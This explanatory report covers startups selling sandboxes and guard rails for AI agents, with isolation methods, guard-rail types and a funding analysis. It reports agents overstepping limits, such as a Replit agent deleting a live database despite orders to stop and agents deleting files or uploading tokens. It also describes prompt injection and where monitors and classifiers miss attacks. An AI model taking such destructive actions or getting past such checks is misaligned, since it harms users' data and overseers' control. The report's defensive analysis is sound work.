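# Startups selling sandboxes and guard rails for AI agents, and how to judge whether the demand is real

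## What agent sandboxes and guard rails are and how they work

AI agents are AI models that use tools to run code, browse websites and change files with little human input. An agent sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits what an agent, or the code it writes, can reach. A guard rail is a check outside the model that inspects or blocks the agent's inputs, outputs or actions. Since 2023, and especially in 2025 and 2026, investors have put money into many companies that sell one or both. These companies may be addressing a lasting problem, or one that will go away because models improve or the makers of agents fix it themselves. Many of them may also exist mainly because investors followed other investors.

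People discussing such a niche tend to conflate three questions: whether the problem will last, whether a separate product for it will last, and whether independent companies selling that product will last. The answers can differ. Agents could go on deleting the wrong files for decades, but if every agent came with free protection, nobody would need a separate product. Or customers could keep buying sandboxes as a distinct service but buy them all from a few large cloud providers, leaving no independent start-ups.

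Need and demand can also differ. Need is exposure to a harm that a product could reduce, and demand is willingness to pay for the product, whether or not it reduces that harm. A hobbyist who runs an unrestricted agent on a laptop full of passwords needs protection but may never pay for it. A company that rents ten thousand sandboxes because it wants ten thousand small computers for an hour adds to demand, and it might rent just as many if agents never did anything wrong.

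### How an agent works and how it goes wrong

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the software developer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model itself only produces text. An ordinary program around it, the runtime, combines the user's request, some stored memory and a list of available tools into a first message and sends it to the model. If the reply contains a tool call, such as a command to run or a page to fetch, the runtime carries it out, adds the result to the list of messages and sends the longer list back. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is complete or the runtime reaches its step limit.

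Every effect an agent has on the world therefore passes through software that someone can restrict or inspect without changing the model, and sandboxes and guard rails both rely on this. One weakness of the loop is that whatever a tool returns goes into the same list as the user's instructions, and models do not reliably keep the two apart. Text placed in a web page, a file or an email can make an agent follow someone else's instructions, an attack called prompt injection. Pirch and colleagues examined four open-source agents, including the very popular OpenClaw, and found that all four put trusted and untrusted text into the same context.

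Many accidents happen without an attacker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a safety check in the AI company's coding agent, gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The agent may be overeager and go beyond what the user would approve. It may misjudge how far the effects reach, for example by mistaking a shared database for a test one. It may have read a prompt injection. Or the model may be pursuing a goal of its own, though Anthropic wrote that it was not seeing this in practice at the time. The company's internal incident log includes an agent that deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, one that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and one that tried to alter the structure of a production database. Anthropic attributed all three to overeagerness.

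### One coding task, from start to clean-up

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test in a private repository. The agent can run inside the sandbox with the code, or it can stay outside and send in only its commands. Willison calls the second arrangement the external sandbox pattern. The steps are much the same in both cases.

The quickest way to start a sandbox is from a snapshot, a saved copy of a prepared machine's disk and sometimes its memory. Cloudflare, a network and cloud company that sells sandboxes, says that booting a sandbox, copying in a small public repository and installing its packages typically takes 30 seconds, while restoring the same state from a backup takes two. Packages cause most of the delay. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) timed a container, a common form of sandbox, whose stored image was not yet on the machine. The code could run after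 17.4 seconds, of which 15.0 were spent downloading and unpacking the image layer that held three Python packages. Starting the container and loading the packages took 2.1 seconds. When a snapshot of memory with a package already loaded was restored, the sandbox was ready in 0.29 to 0.42 seconds.

Snapshots have a cost of their own, because a bigger one takes longer to restore. Sivaraman and colleagues fitted the relation on 50 snapshots of different sizes:

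start-up time in seconds = 0.32 + 0.0031 × (snapshot size in megabytes) + (loading time of any package the snapshot lacks)

By this formula, a 32-megabyte snapshot with four popular data-analysis packages restores in about 0.42 seconds. A script that also needs a fifth package, XGBoost, waits another 0.7 seconds. The provider has to guess which packages to include, and the agent's first command is not a reliable guide, because in 30.8% of the 6,833 agent sessions analysed, the agent asked for new packages after its first turn. Much of what a sandbox vendor sells is skill at predicting what agents will need and keeping it ready, which improves speed but has little to do with protection.

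Next, the agent needs the repository. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes one careful way to provide it, used in an open-source system from a small developer. The system runs each job in a microVM, a small virtual machine that has its own operating-system kernel and starts in a fraction of a second. It copies the developer's files to a read-only disk, leaving out anything that looks like a password or key file, and adds an empty writable layer on top. The agent can edit any file in the workspace, but its edits are saved in the writable layer, so the originals don't change. Anything it writes outside the workspace is held in memory and is lost when the machine shuts down.

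The agent then runs the test, reads the failure, edits the code and runs the test again. The sandbox passes output back as it appears and caps processor time, memory and the number of processes so a runaway program cannot take down the host machine. The sandbox is idle for much of this time because the agent is waiting for the model, which is why Cloudflare charges only for processor time in active use.

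The code eventually needs the network, to install a package or look something up. Egress control restricts which outside addresses a sandbox may contact. In Ghosh's system the virtual machine has no network card, and each connection goes through a proxy, a relay program on the host that checks the address against a list. If the address isn't listed, the connection can wait up to two minutes for a person to approve it. A sandbox needs both file limits and network limits. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* points out that without network limits a hijacked agent could send out the files it can read, and that without file limits the network limits are easy to undo. With both in place, Anthropic's engineers saw 84% fewer permission requests in their own use of the company's coding agent. Fewer interruptions are also a selling point for users who don't think about attackers.

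The agent may also need a key to prove who it is, for instance to download a private package. An agent that can read a key can send it anywhere, so the sandbox holds only a placeholder, and the proxy replaces it with the real key as the request leaves. In Ghosh's system, the proxy does this in only one header field, and only in requests to hosts that the user has tied to that key. It blocks the key in any other traffic it can read. Cloudflare sells a similar feature. The cloud version of Anthropic's coding agent applies the idea to code repositories. Its proxy attaches the real token only after checking that the agent is pushing to the branch the user configured. The agent never holds the real credentials in these systems, but it can still use the account in any way the proxy and the service allow.

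When the agent finishes, somebody decides which of its changes to keep. Ghosh's system turns the changes into a patch, a list of edits, and checks each file before writing it to the developer's own copy. The sandbox can then be deleted. Other products pause the sandbox and save its disk so that the agent can resume after a code review, or copy one prepared state into several sandboxes so that several agents can try the same task in parallel. Copying and resetting matter most in post-training, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks, often in many sandboxes at once. AI developers buying sandboxes for this want thousands of identical machines that return quickly to a known state. They mostly run code they trust, and use isolation to keep one practice run from interfering with another.

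### The isolation methods

Products differ in how they contain the agent. *A field guide to sandboxes for AI* (Cardoso, 2026) divides the choice of a sandbox into boundary, policy and lifecycle. The boundary is the line that the code inside should not be able to cross. The policy lists what the code may access within that boundary, such as folders and network addresses, and the lifecycle determines what survives between runs. Vendors advertise the boundary most, and comparing their offers takes some knowledge of operating systems.

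To open a file or a network connection, a program must make a system call, which is a request for the kernel to do it. The kernel is the core of the operating system and runs with full privileges. If it has a bug in how it handles a system call, a hostile program may be able to exploit the bug and gain those privileges. Isolation methods differ mainly in which kernel the untrusted code calls. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) sorts them into a kernel shared with the host, a language runtime, and a separate kernel. Cardoso adds a fourth category for gVisor, which fits none of these well.

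The lightest methods are rules enforced by the host's kernel. Linux has Landlock and seccomp, macOS has Seatbelt, and small tools such as bubblewrap build on similar kernel features. They let a user specify which folders a program may read or write, and the kernel blocks everything else. They need no separate machine, which suits an agent on a developer's laptop.

Containers, which most programmers know through Docker, also share the host's kernel. They give each program its own view of files, processes and network, and limit the resources it can use. This is often enough for a company running its own software. Cardoso considers it insufficient for code from strangers, or from an agent that strangers can steer, because any kernel bug that the code can reach is a bug in the host. Hardening a container reduces the number of ways to reach the kernel, but the container still shares that kernel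 with the host.

gVisor, which Google released in 2018, puts a second kernel in between. It is an ordinary program, written in the language Go, that receives the untrusted code's system calls and answers most of them itself. According to figures that Cardoso quotes from the project, it needs only 53 kinds of system call to the real kernel, or 68 with networking, where Docker's default settings let through hundreds. The cost is compatibility and speed. gVisor reimplements Linux incompletely, so some software fails on it, and programs that make many system calls slow down.

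Untrusted code in a language runtime makes no system calls at all. WebAssembly is a compact code format whose programs can use only the functions that the surrounding application provides, so a program cannot open a folder unless the application gives it access. V8 isolates do something similar for JavaScript, with many separate instances of one language engine inside a single process, and Cloudflare's older Workers service runs many customers' code this way. These sandboxes start almost instantly, and many fit on one machine. But they cannot run a normal Linux shell, a package manager or most existing programs, so they suit small tools better than a coding agent that needs a whole computer. Their protection also depends on which functions the application provides, and an application that gives its WebAssembly program a function for running arbitrary commands removes that protection.

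MicroVMs give untrusted code its own complete kernel, isolated by the processor's virtualisation features. Code that compromises this kernel must still break through the thin layer of software that runs the virtual machine to reach the host. Amazon built the best-known such layer, Firecracker, for its own cloud services and deliberately kept it small, with a handful of virtual devices. Kata Containers wraps ordinary containers in a lightweight virtual machine, so a company can keep its container tools and still get a separate kernel. Each Kata machine must run that extra kernel, and booting it adds delay. Cardoso recommends microVMs for services that run agents for many outside customers, gVisor or a hardened container for a company hosting an agent for itself, and WebAssembly or isolates for narrow tools.

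Engineer's Codex's *What every dev should know about AI sandboxes*, a newsletter article, lists which sandboxing methods vendors use. E2B and Vercel use Firecracker, Modal uses gVisor, and Daytona uses containers with Kata as an option. All four build on technology that others can also use. Amazon developed Firecracker, and Google developed gVisor.

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) compares start-up times for most of these methods. The table adds Cardoso's estimate for WebAssembly and the 125 milliseconds that Engineer's Codex reports for Firecracker.

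| Method | What lies between the code and the host | Start-up time | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system rules | Rules in the shared kernel | About 6 ms (Sandlock), 30 ms (bubblewrap) | A kernel bug exposes the host |
| Containers | Separate views of the shared kernel | About 300 ms (Docker without administrator rights) | A kernel bug exposes the host; images to download |
| gVisor | A second kernel running as an ordinary program | About 200 ms | Some software fails; system calls slow down |
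| WebAssembly and V8 isolates | A language runtime | Microseconds to milliseconds (WebAssembly) | No ordinary Linux programs |
| MicroVMs (Firecracker) | A separate kernel and hardware virtualisation | About 100 to 125 ms | Needs virtualisation on the host; two kernels to keep patched |

These numbers are less reliable than they look. Wang works for the company behind Sandlock, and the paper's tests timed only Sandlock and ordinary Docker, which took about 44 times as long. The other entries are rough figures for comparison. Cardoso warns that the 125 milliseconds usually cover only the boot, not the time spent setting up storage and networking. Measurements of whole services vary much more. *New Kids* (2026), a study of newer platforms that start code on request, found that Fly.io took a median of 1,523 milliseconds to answer from a cold start and 7 milliseconds when a machine was already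 running.

For most agent work, the choice of isolation method barely changes how long the user waits. *Airlock* (2026) ran OpenClaw on the same tasks with and without its own sandbox, six times each. Local processing rose 28%, from 1.54 to 1.97 seconds per step, but calls to the model took more than 70% of the total time either way, about 65 seconds per task, so the user would notice a much smaller difference. A gap of 100 milliseconds between two isolation methods is a weak reason to prefer one vendor when Sivaraman and colleagues lost 15 seconds to downloading packages. The gap matters more for a tool that runs dozens of very short commands a minute, the case Sandlock was built for.

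Even with a perfect boundary, a sandbox needs the right policy. An agent that can read a repository and reach an outside address can leak the repository through that address, even from inside the strongest microVM. Cardoso observes that many agent sandbox failures are of this kind and involve no break in the boundary.

### The types of guard rail

Guard rails try to deal with what the policy allows. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* explains that, in the company's coding agent, permission settings determine whether an action runs, and isolation restricts what the action can reach once it runs. Products on the permission side vary more than sandboxes do, and vendors use the same words for very different things. Toyoda, Leung and U's *guardscope* (2026) sorts these products by where they sit and what they examine.

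The first guard rails were text classifiers. Llama Guard, from Meta, is a small language model that sorts prompts and replies into hazard categories. NeMo Guardrails, from Nvidia, lets a developer write sequences of checks around each call to a model, and LlamaFirewall combines a detector for manipulated prompts with a scan of the code an agent writes. These tools grew out of work on chatbots, where the harm is in the text itself. *AgentTrust* (2026), which proposes a rival product, argues that a classifier such as Llama Guard classifies a command to erase a disk partly by the surrounding text and does not consider that the command is irreversible.

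Newer classifiers check an agent's actions. Anthropic's auto mode, described in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed tool calls. It leaves out the agent's own explanations, which could sway its decision, and the tools' output, where injected text arrives. A quick first pass answers only yes or no and errs towards blocking, then a slower pass reasons about whatever the first one flagged. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff, the first pass alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two passes together blocked only 0.4%. However, the second pass also lets more harmful actions through. Together, the passes missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. The 17% figure is based on about nine misses, so the true rate could be a good deal higher or lower.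 In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up some proposed changes has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

Even with a 17% miss rate, the classifier seems to catch far more than the people it replaces. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests for approval. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier stopped 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were probably careless because they worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at stake. Still, users of the real product approve 97% of requests, and the testers grew less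 watchful as sessions went on. A product that only asks a person to confirm each step may therefore add very little protection late in a long session.

Policy checks on tool calls replace judgement with rules. A rule might allow the refund tool to run only for amounts under 100 dollars, or only for the customer who opened the conversation. The research system Progent applies such rules to tool names and arguments, while another, CaMeL, derives permissions from the user's original request and controls where data may flow. Someone has to write the rules, though, and most company policies exist as prose. *NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies into checks on tool calls and verifies those checks before the agent runs. Several of the systems in its comparison, including ShieldAgent and GuardAgent, still call a language model each time they check an action. This makes them more flexible in unforeseen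 cases, but it reintroduces the risk that the model judges wrongly. Toyoda and colleagues know of only one published test in which attackers adapted their attack to a policy-based check. Progent withstood the attack, which is encouraging, but one test with a single attack template is limited evidence.

A gateway checks calls on the connection between the agent and its tools. Many tools now connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard, so one gateway can cover many of them. Examples include Agentgateway, Envoy AI Gateway and Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) tested whether a company could instead give the model an explicit list of allowed tools and forbid it to use any others. The models did not reliably keep to the list. A gateway that hid forbidden tools and checked each call reduced unauthorised calls to zero. This result follows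 from the design, because the gateway blocks any call that isn't permitted, but it holds only if the system that issues permissions and the catalogue of tools are sound.

Identity and permission systems supply those permissions by treating an agent somewhat like an employee, with an identity, a role, and tokens that open certain tools. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes one commercial product, VotalAI's LLM Shield, that issues these identities and links them to the login systems companies already run, such as Okta or Microsoft Entra. The product checks each agent's role before a tool runs. This check adds almost no running time, and most of the delay comes from the language models that screen content alongside it. A permission check does not stop an agent from making foolish use of a tool it is allowed to use.

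Finally, activity monitors record what an agent does. AgentSight and Tetragon monitor the agent from outside, at the operating system level, and log the processes it starts and the connections it opens. A company can use the log to see what happened and write better rules, but the log doesn't stop anything unless someone connects it to a system that raises alarms or blocks actions.

All of these controls can check only the actions that pass through the point where they sit, a limit that Toyoda and colleagues built a test for. A gateway receives tool requests in full, including their arguments, but only those that somebody has routed through it. Kernel monitoring covers nearly everything an agent does but doesn't record contents, so a harmless upload and a theft can look alike. A product's accuracy on a test set therefore means little until the buyer knows what share of the agent's actions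 the product would check.

### Which product reduces which harm

Prasakis distinguishes between a sandbox's two jobs, protecting the host machine from the agent and preventing data inside the sandbox from leaving. The first depends mostly on the sandbox's boundary, and the second depends on its network policy. Every useful policy leaves gaps by design, because an agent with no files and no connections can't do any work. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* warns that any setup with network access can leak what the agent can read, and that any setup with a writable project folder can damage the project. According to its October 2025 documentation, the filter in Anthropic's own sandbox restricted which domains a program could contact but did not otherwise inspect the traffic. Ghosh describes the same limit in Tracekit Box, which controls where the agent can connect but not what it sends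 there.

The examples in the table come from Anthropic's two accounts of auto mode, except the deleted folder, which is a common worry about agents on laptops.

| Harm | Example | What a sandbox can do | What a guard rail can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted files | An agent wipes a developer's home folder | Keeps the agent out of folders it has no access to; a copy or patch protects the originals of the rest | Block destructive commands or ask a person first |
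| Stolen data | An upload to an internal drive fails, and the agent tries to publish the report on a public site | Blocks addresses that are not on the list; does nothing about data sent to a permitted one | Compare the contents and destination with what the user asked for |
| Misuse of a permitted account | An agent asked for read-only access to billing reaches for a role with full administrative control | Keeps the key itself out of the agent's hands; cannot judge how the agent uses the account | Limit the account's role and the arguments of each call |
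| A wrong but permitted action | Told to "cancel my job", an agent picks the job with the closest name, which may belong to someone else | Nothing | A classifier may notice the poor match with the request; a rule usually will not |

The best-known accident of this period belongs in the lower half of the table. During a 12-day experiment by the software investor Jason Lemkin, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,196 businesses. As Engineer's Codex recounts, Lemkin had told it repeatedly, in capital letters, to make no more changes. The database was outside any sandbox that could have held the agent, and the agent had working access to it, so using a microVM instead of a container would have made no difference. Withholding access to the live database would have prevented the loss, and a check on destructive commands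 might have. Withholding access doesn't require buying anything, but someone has to plan for it before the agent starts.

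## Counting the companies and the money

Eleven companies that sell sandboxes, guard rails or similar products have announced about $1.4 billion of new investment since July 2025. More than three quarters of it went to Modal, a cloud company that also sells many other products. Depending on which companies are counted, investors have either funded a crowded niche or mainly made one very large investment in a cloud company. People who have tried to count the companies in this field have defined it very differently.

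### The terms of a funding round

A seed round is a young company's first substantial sale of shares to outside investors, usually to pay for building a product and finding the first customers. Later rounds are lettered in order. A Series A typically pays for turning an early product into a business, and Series B, C and D pay for growth. A round's name doesn't indicate its size. The start-up Runta raised $20 million in a seed round, and E2B raised $21 million in a Series A.

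The lead investor negotiates the price and terms, usually puts in the most money and often takes a seat on the board. The valuation is the price that the deal implies for the whole company. A post-money valuation includes the new cash, so

share of the company sold = amount raised ÷ post-money valuation

Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, puts Modal's valuation in October 2026 at $15.75 billion post-money. Modal raised $750 million in that round, so investors bought 4.8% of the company. The valuation prices the rest of the company at the same rate, so adding up valuations doesn't show how much investors have paid.

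### How the wave grew

The earliest of these companies sold a place to run code that a language model had written. Vasek Mlejnsky and Tomas Valenta founded E2B in 2023. E2B says they had connected an agent to sandbox technology from an earlier developer tool, then shifted their focus from the agent to the sandbox it ran in. In SiliconANGLE's *E2B shares its vision of sandboxed, cloud environments for every AI agent* (2025), Mlejnsky says that cloud companies had designed their services for people, and agents could not use them efficiently. By July 2025, when E2B published *We Raised $21M to Give Fortune 100 Cloud for AI Agents*, its pitch had grown from running snippets of code to giving every agent its own computer. Modal has also run sandboxes since 2023, on a platform it built for other kinds of computing.

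Ivan Burazin, Goran Draganić and Vedran Jukić founded Daytona in 2023 to automate software development environments for large companies. Zakin and Zhang (2026), two early investors, recall in *A Computer for Every Agent* that the founders changed course at the end of 2024, when they realised that agents would need such environments too. Burazin told Kahn (2026), in *Daytona, a startup building the ‘agentic cloud,’ valued at $1 billion*, that they "basically gave our competitors all our customers, rebuilt everything" and relaunched with about three months of revenue left in the bank.

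The switch was drastic commercially, but the two products are similar. Human developers and coding agents both need a clean computer with the right packages on it, so a company that knows how to supply one group can try to supply the other. That probably explains some of the crowding. This example also reflects survivorship bias, since *Fortune* rarely profiles founders who made the same switch and ran out of money.

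Established companies joined in, including Fly.io, a general hosting company that launched its Sprites sandboxes in January 2026. Willison, some of whose work Fly.io sponsors, welcomed them. He had predicted the same week that "we're due a Challenger disaster with respect to coding agent security". Then the open-source agent OpenClaw set off a burst of small tools for people running agents on their own machines. *Sandbox Types Compared*, a guide from Edera, which sells isolation software, links the burst to an OpenClaw agent that deleted part of an inbox despite emphatic orders to stop. The inbox belonged to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs.

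Gavriel Cohen wrote the first line of NanoClaw, a more guarded alternative to OpenClaw, on 29 January 2026. Six weeks later Cohen's company, NanoCo, had a term sheet (an investor's written offer), according to *Meet the brothers who turned a homegrown AI agent* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

Companies that supervise agents were raising money over the same months. Runlayer appeared in late 2025 with a product for tools connected through MCP. By June 2026 it had widened the product to cover agents and plug-ins across a whole company, as Lazarus (2026) reports in *Vinod Khosla wanted ‘every available dollar’ of Runlayer’s funding round*. Dante Security, Mint Security and KERNEL, which runs web browsers for agents, announced funding rounds in the eight days to 1 December 2026.

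### Where to draw the boundary

Edera sorts sandboxes by whether the user is developing software or running it in production, and by whether the user operates the sandbox or rents it from someone else's cloud. These categories help buyers, because a developer protecting a laptop and a company renting thousands of machines need different things. They are less useful for counting money, because the tools for laptops are nearly all free and one company can sell in several categories.

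For counting the money, a better test is what a company would have left to sell if nobody wanted agent sandboxes or guard rails. E2B and Daytona would have almost nothing, so they belong in any count, as do some smaller sellers. In *Freestyle*, the April 2026 thread on the forum Hacker News where a company of that name launched its sandboxes, one reader immediately asked how they differed from those of Modal, Daytona, Blaxel, E2B and Vercel. Edera adds Isorun to the list.

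Modal gets less than a third of its revenue from sandboxes, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Modal raises $750M at $15.75bn valuation as run rate tops $1bn*. AI companies also pay it for time on graphics chips, where they train and run their models. Counting all of Modal's funding would therefore overstate investment in sandboxes, but leaving Modal out would omit one of the biggest sellers. Cloudflare, Vercel and Fly.io are even harder to count because they fund their sandbox work from general budgets, so no funding round will show how much they spend on it.

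KERNEL is harder to classify. It runs its browsers in the cloud, which keeps the agent's browsing off the user's machine. But according to *KERNEL raises a $60M Series B at a $600M valuation* (Dina, 2026), the service also keeps agents logged in to their users' accounts, helps them get past websites' bot-blocking systems, and lets them pay at checkout, all of which increase what an agent can reach. KERNEL therefore belongs in a count of companies that supply computers to agents, but the case for counting it among those that protect people from agents is much weaker.

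Arga Labs sells working copies of business software, in which developers can watch an agent make mistakes before they connect it to the real product. The company says it can copy any such product in under 12 hours with complete fidelity. Pulse 2.0's *Arga Labs Raises $10 Million Seed Funding* repeats this claim without testing it. The copies are sandboxes in the ordinary sense of the word, but they don't protect anyone once the agent is using the real software.

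The guard-rail companies also differ from one another. Runlayer gives employees approved ways to use agents and gives the security team a single screen showing what each agent did. Mint finds, monitors and blocks risky actions, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Mint Security raises $35M to stop AI agents going off script*. Dante traces the agents in a workplace and assigns each one a human owner, as Dina (2026) reports in *Dante Security exits stealth with $10M to make AI agents accountable*. Raindrop reads the records of agents already at work and flags made-up answers, misused tools and changes in behaviour after a model upgrade, according to Dina's *Raindrop Series A takes it to $50m for agent monitoring* (2026). Much of Raindrop's work is quality control, which an engineering team might buy for reasons other than security.

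Runta and NanoCo both combine sandboxes with guard rails. Dina (2026) explains in *a16z leads a $20M seed in AI agent startup Runta* that Runta runs its customers' agents in isolated environments and limits what they can access and spend. NanoCo puts the whole agent in a sandbox and requires a person's approval for sensitive actions. But it charges a monthly price for the agent itself, an office assistant, so on a strict reading NanoCo builds containment for its own use rather than to sell.

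### What the existing counts include

The largest count comes from a Hacker News thread of 19 March 2026, "Ask HN: The new wave of AI agent sandboxes?" (item 47444917). AInauten News' *The new wave of AI agent sandboxes* (2026), a news aggregator's summary of the thread, puts the total at over 35 active projects from the past year alone, including E2B, Modal, Daytona, Capsule, DenoSandbox and AgentFence. The time frame is inexact, since E2B and Modal had both been running sandboxes since 2023. The total counts projects regardless of size, so a weekend project counts the same as a company worth billions.

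Prasakis tabulated 22 sandboxes, including SideKernel, the free tool for Apple computers that the paper introduces. Prasakis was looking for SideKernel's rivals, and the list leans toward similar tools. Eighteen of the 22 run on the user's own machine, and 17 of those are open source. Only Daytona, Deno, E2B and Sprites run on someone else's servers. Modal is missing, and Prasakis doesn't claim the list is complete. Prasakis lists Daytona as open source but notes that it moved its code into private repositories in June 2026.

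The two lists overlap, so adding them would count E2B, Daytona, Capsule and Deno twice. Such lists are also not independent of one another. Edera's guide says its author "cribbed from existing lists of sandboxes", and others have probably done the same.

Most of Prasakis's 22 sandboxes do not come from start-ups looking for investors. Only E2B and Daytona belong to companies whose funding rounds appear below. Docker, Deno and Fly.io had other products before they offered sandboxes, and many of the rest are tools that their developers gave away. After an informal look, Edera's author found the local sandboxes mostly "vibecoded", meaning that an AI model wrote them with little human review.

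A Hacker News thread that ATechGuy started in January 2026, *Why are so many rolling out their own AI/LLM agent sandboxing solution*, helps explain the numbers. It drew 18 comments. One developer found a short script and a Docker file simpler than finding and learning somebody else's complicated tool. Another compared sandboxes to the login systems that everyone used to write for themselves, which were easy to build badly and too varied for one standard to fit them all. A third had built a sandbox for internal use and was considering selling it as a separate service. These comments are only anecdotes, but they fit the lists. When developers can build a usable sandbox from free parts in a few days, the number of projects mostly reflects how easy they are to build.

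In *Sandboxes*, the essayist crystalxtang gets a far smaller number by asking which independent providers matter. The essay names Modal, E2B and Daytona, followed by a long tail of specialists. Whether the market looks crowded or concentrated therefore depends on which list is used, since one has more than 35 sellers and the other has about three.

### The rounds

Modal, Daytona and KERNEL account for most of the dated valuations. Modal was worth $1.1 billion when it raised money in September 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Serverless AI infrastructure startup Modal Labs seals $355M funding round* (2026). Modal (2026) announced a post-money valuation of $4.65 billion in May 2026, and by that October it had reached $15.75 billion, about 14 times the figure of 13 months earlier. Daytona was labeled a billion-dollar company by October 2026, but not when it announced its Series A that February.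 KERNEL reached a valuation of $600 million about a year after its first rounds.

The table lists the rounds announced up to 5 December 2026. A dash marks a missing detail.

| Company | Round | Amount | Valuation | Lead investor | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | Series A, July 2025 | $21M | — | Insight Partners | E2B |
| Modal | September 2025 | — | $1.1B | — | SiliconANGLE |
| Runlayer | Seed, late 2025 | $11M | — | Felicis | Lazarus |
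| KERNEL | Seed and Series A together, late 2025 | $22M | — | — | Dina |
| Daytona | Series A, February 2026 | $24M | — | FirstMark | Daytona |
| NanoCo | Seed, May 2026 | $12M | — | Valley Capital Partners | Lichtenberg |
| Modal | Series C, May 2026 | $355M | $4.65B | General Catalyst and Redpoint | Modal |
| Runlayer | Series A, June 2026 | $30M | — | Felicis | Lazarus |
| Runta | Seed, July 2026 | $20M | Over $100M | Andreessen Horowitz | Dina |
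| Raindrop | Series A, September 2026 | Undisclosed | — | CRV | Dina |
| Modal | Series D, October 2026 | $750M | $15.75B | Accel | Stanciuc |
| Daytona | Series B, October 2026 | $60M | $1B | FirstMark | Kahn |
| Dante Security | November 2026 | $10M | — | NFX | Dina |
| KERNEL | Series B, December 2026 | $60M | $600M | Lightspeed | Dina |
| Mint Security | December 2026 | $35M | — | — (Accel and Dell Technologies Capital took part) | Stanciuc |
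| Arga Labs | Seed | $10M | — | General Catalyst | Pulse 2.0 |

The $50 million in the headlines about Raindrop is the total the company has raised, not the size of its new round, which it has not disclosed. Dina takes Runta's valuation from a report in *The Information*, a technology news site. Runlayer's two rounds add up to $41 million, while Lazarus gives a total of $42 million, but the difference could be rounding. Daytona's figures are consistent. AlleyWatch, a site that tracks start-up funding, put its total at $31 million after the Series A, and the Series B brought that to the $91 million Kahn reports.

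E2B had raised a total of $32 million after its Series A, according to Laoun (2025), in *Czech-founded startup E2B secures $21M Series A to build the cloud runtime*. The company's own list of milestones, which it has kept up to October 2026, includes no later round. One of the first companies in the field has therefore gone more than a year without announcing new money, while Modal has raised three times and Daytona twice. E2B may not have needed any, or it may not have found a price it liked, and the list doesn't show which.

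The investors overlap too, so the sixteen rounds were not decided by sixteen separate groups of people. Accel has invested in Modal, KERNEL and Mint, General Catalyst in Modal and Arga, and Lightspeed in KERNEL and Raindrop.

### How concentrated the money is

The amounts in the table add up to $1,420 million. Modal's two 2026 rounds make up $1,105 million of that, or 78%. Its October round alone is larger than all the other amounts combined, including its May round. The missing amounts could not change Modal's share much. If all of Raindrop's $50 million had arrived in September, the share would still be 75%, and adding Modal's September 2025 round would raise it again.

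One way to measure how concentrated the money is among these companies is to calculate an effective number of companies, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each company's share. Economists call that sum the Herfindahl index and use it to measure market concentration. Ten companies with equal shares would give an effective number of ten, but if one of them had nearly all the money, the number would be close to one. Without Modal, the shares run from 27% for Daytona to 3% for Arga and Dante. Their squares add up to 0.18, so the effective number of companies is about 5.6.

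The table shows the total under different rules for what to count. The second row includes only 30% of Modal's funding, roughly the share of its revenue that comes from sandboxes. Every total excludes Raindrop's undisclosed round.

| What the sum includes | Total | Largest share | Effective number of companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the disclosed amounts | $1,420M | Modal, 78% | 1.6 |
| The same, with 30% of Modal's money | About $647M | Modal, 51% | 3.3 |
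| Everyone except Modal | $315M | Daytona, 27% | 5.6 |
| Companies selling only sandboxes (E2B and Daytona) | $105M | Daytona, 80% | 1.5 |

The second row is a rough estimate, because investors were paying for what they expected Modal to become, and nobody outside the company knows how much of that expectation concerned sandboxes. The estimate is still probably more accurate than counting Modal in full or leaving it out.

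The total varies by a factor of more than 13 depending on which companies are counted. Most of the $1.4 billion figure for agent sandboxes is money raised by Modal, which rents out graphics chips. The companies that sell only sandboxes raised $105 million in these rounds. The guard-rail companies raised $86 million plus whatever Raindrop raised, the browser and test companies $92 million, and Runta and NanoCo $32 million between them. Outside Modal, the money is spread fairly evenly over products that do quite different jobs, so the failure of one kind of product would not necessarily hurt the others.

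These are small sums by the standards of venture capital in 2026. AlleyWatch's *The Weekly Notable Startup Funding Report* (2026) counted 27 notable rounds worth $4 billion in the week that ended on 14 November. All the funding in the table, raised over about 16 months, equals a little over a third of that amount, or 8% without Modal. Total funding for cybersecurity companies would be a fairer comparison, since guard-rail companies compete for the same investors and corporate budgets. A week of general start-up funding only gives a sense of scale, but it suggests that, at least outside Modal, the wave is less of a mania than readers of technology news might suppose.

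Lazarus's article on Runlayer gives a much bigger number, valuing the "agentic AI security market" at $55 billion in 2026. This is an estimate of market size, so it isn't comparable to a sum of investments. The same article puts all spending on agentic AI this year at $201.9 billion, which would mean that an oddly high share, more than a quarter, goes on security. The two estimates may define their markets differently, in which case the ratio means little. The $55 billion is also hard to interpret without knowing what it includes.

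### Daytona's existing investors

Burazin told Kahn that existing investors supplied about $50 million of Daytona's $60 million Series B. The participants who drew attention included Patrick Collison of Stripe, Tobi Lütke of Shopify, and the investment arms of Qualcomm, Samsung and Okta, but most of the money came from other investors. FirstMark led the round, as it had led the Series A eight months earlier, when its partner Matt Turck joined Daytona's board.

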